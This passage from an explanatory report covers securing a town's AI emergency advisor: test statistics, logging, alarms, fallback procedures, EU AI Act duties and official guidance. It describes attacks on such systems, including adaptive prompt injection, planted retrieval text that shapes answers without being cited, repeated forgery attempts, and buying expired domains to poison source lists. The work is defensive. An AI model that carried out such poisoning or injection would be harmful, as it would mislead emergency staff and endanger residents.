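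Some comparisons exaggerate the gap between results on fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low failure rates on fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time on adaptive ones. Part of the difference may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks covered only 40 of those cases, which were already known to be vulnerable.

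An adaptive attack can also fail because the attacker is weak. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), none of three adaptive attacks did better than the fixed one against the full defence, but one of the three could not produce any forged text for 40 of its 72 targets. A town should therefore ask who attacked its advisor, how much they knew and how long they had, as well as how often they succeeded.

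### How many test runs are enough

Suppose the town wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its advisor fails in less than 1% of runs.

1. If the advisor failed in exactly 1% of runs, it would have a 99% chance of getting through one run without failing.
2. Its chance of getting through n independent runs without failing would be 0.99^n.
3. The town needs this chance to be no more than 5%. It is 5.004% for 298 runs and 4.95% for 299.

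The town therefore needs 299 independent runs without a failure. If it allows for one failure, it needs 473 runs. To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 runs with no failures. Five full exercises without a failure would show only that the rate is below about 45%.

The runs must be independent. Repeating 13 scenarios 23 times each gives 299 runs, but if the advisor behaves the same way each time a scenario is repeated, they count as only 13. The town could then claim only that the failure rate is below about 21%.

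The claim also covers only conditions like those in the test. If every forgery in the test was a text message, the result does not apply to a forged gauge reading, and a forger can use a kind of forgery that the town did not test. A new version of the language model needs its own test, so the contract should forbid the supplier to change the model without warning.

Even a low failure rate per attempt may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each forged message has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. When CAISI tried each of five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to nearly 100%, so some attacks must have kept failing.

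### Logs and alarms during use

For each claim, the advisor's log should contain the original input, when someone made the observation, when the input arrived, which checks the claim passed and who acted on it. The town should keep its own copies of online posts, because their authors can delete them. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends tracking where data came from and the path it takes through the system, and keeping a signed record of changes that people can add to but not alter.

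The log should include everything the language model received, not just the sources it cited. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* reports that some attacks succeeded despite a filter on retrieved passages, and that the answers cited none of the forged passages. In 450 trials without planted text, the system never gave the attacker's answer. Staff who checked only the citations would have missed the planted text that caused these answers.

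An alarm should also sound when a feed goes silent, sends far more messages than usual or changes its format. The NSA mentions a switch from miles to kilometres as one possible cause of trouble. If an update switched a river gauge from metres to feet, an ordinary reading of 4.2 would become 13.8 and look like a flood.

According to the NSA, slow changes are more likely to be drift, in which the data gradually stop resembling the model's training data, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to be an attack. This is a poor guide in an emergency, because a real flood changes readings abruptly and a forger can change them slowly. The alarm should prompt staff to check the feed without indicating a cause.

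Too many alarms would make staff ignore them. Suppose the system checks each of 20 feeds once a minute. If one check in 1,000 raises a false alarm, staff will get about 29 false alarms a day. At a rate of one in 100,000, they would get about two a week.

### Working without the advisor

In case the advisor fails completely or staff discover that someone has tampered with it, they need a paper list of phone numbers, a way to read the gauges directly, and simple rules worked out beforehand. For the dam, one rule might be to send the inspector after an unconfirmed call, and another to evacuate if the caller passes the callback checks.

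To rehearse working without the AI advisor, exercise organisers should switch it off without warning and time how long staff take to reach a decision. Staff also need a rule for when to switch it off in a real emergency, such as after three minutes without an update. Otherwise, they may lose time waiting for it to recover.

### Correcting a decision after a report is withdrawn

Suppose the town evacuated because a resident phoned to report a breach and one gauge raised the alarm. The call has a likelihood ratio of 20 and the gauge alarm 19, and together they put the probability of a breach at about 79%. The resident then admits that she was looking at a different structure. Without her call the probability is 16%, still above the 10% threshold, so the gauge alarm alone justified the evacuation.

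If the gauge alarm also turns out to be false, the probability returns to 1%. The threshold for keeping people away is lower than the 10% threshold for evacuating them, because the town has already borne most of the cost of the evacuation. If keeping them away until morning costs only another 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 9), or about 2.2%. People can therefore go home at 1% but should stay away at 3%, even though 3% would not have justified evacuating them.

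Staff should follow these steps after a withdrawal:

1. Check that the withdrawal is genuine, because someone could forge it to bring people back into danger.
2. Mark the report as withdrawn but keep it in the log.
3. Find every assessment, map and message that relied on the report or a copy of it.
4. Recalculate the probabilities from the remaining original inputs.
5. Send the correction to everyone who received the report, and review any decision that the new probability affects.

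If a report is withdrawn, the advisor should start a new summary instead of asking the language model to ignore the report in the old summary, since research agents can carry a false claim from an early search into their final text.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk AI systems, including those that assess emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or decide which calls get help first. The Act classes these systems as high-risk because they "make decisions in very critical situations" for people's life, health and property (text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

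Another category is safety components in critical infrastructure. The European Commission lists road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, defines a safety component as a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property.

The dam advisor would probably be high-risk because it assesses emergency calls. A separate program that only monitors the dam might be high-risk if the dam supplies drinking water, but this is less clear if the dam only controls floods.

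*High-risk AI systems*, a summary by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists exceptions, including one for systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that translates emergency calls might qualify, but one that estimates the chance of a breach probably would not. A supplier that relies on an exception must document its reasons before putting the system on the market.

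The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, good data, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems*, an unofficial summary, adds that these systems must withstand errors and adversarial attacks, and that their documentation must include the relevant accuracy figures. The Act does not set a maximum error rate. A town should therefore ask the supplier what share of true reports the system rejects, what share of false ones it accepts, and whether the supplier tested it against adaptive attacks.

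These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include emergency calls and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A town that starts using an advisor in early 2027 could therefore have more than three years before the rules apply to it. However, suppliers and users of AI must already take steps to help their staff understand it.

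The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system like the one behind the false report about the Chinese ship would be outside its scope even in Europe. If a civilian emergency service used the same system, the exclusion would not cover that use.

### Official advice

A taxonomy that NIST published in March 2025 classifies attacks on AI by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The attacks include poisoning training data, submitting inputs that a model misclassifies, and hiding instructions in documents. Testers can use the taxonomy as a checklist for planning forgeries, but it creates no legal duties and does not cover honest mistakes by witnesses.

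NSA's guidance is also voluntary. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that co-wrote the guidance, says only that operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged to review" it. Agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand also took part. Much of the guidance concerns training data, so it helps less with a false phone call than with a tampered file.

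Some of the advice needs care in an emergency. For data collected from across the web, the NSA suggests checking that sources agree, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear on many websites. This makes forgery harder, but the Pravda network already has at least 150 sites on which it could post the same forgery. The check could also lead an advisor to reject a true picture that only one witness has posted.

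Some AI training datasets are lists of web links, and anyone who buys an expired address on the list can change what it leads to. The NSA estimates that buying enough addresses to corrupt such a dataset can cost as little as $60. The list of approved sources for a town's AI advisor has the same weakness, so staff should regularly check that each address still belongs to the organisation they approved.
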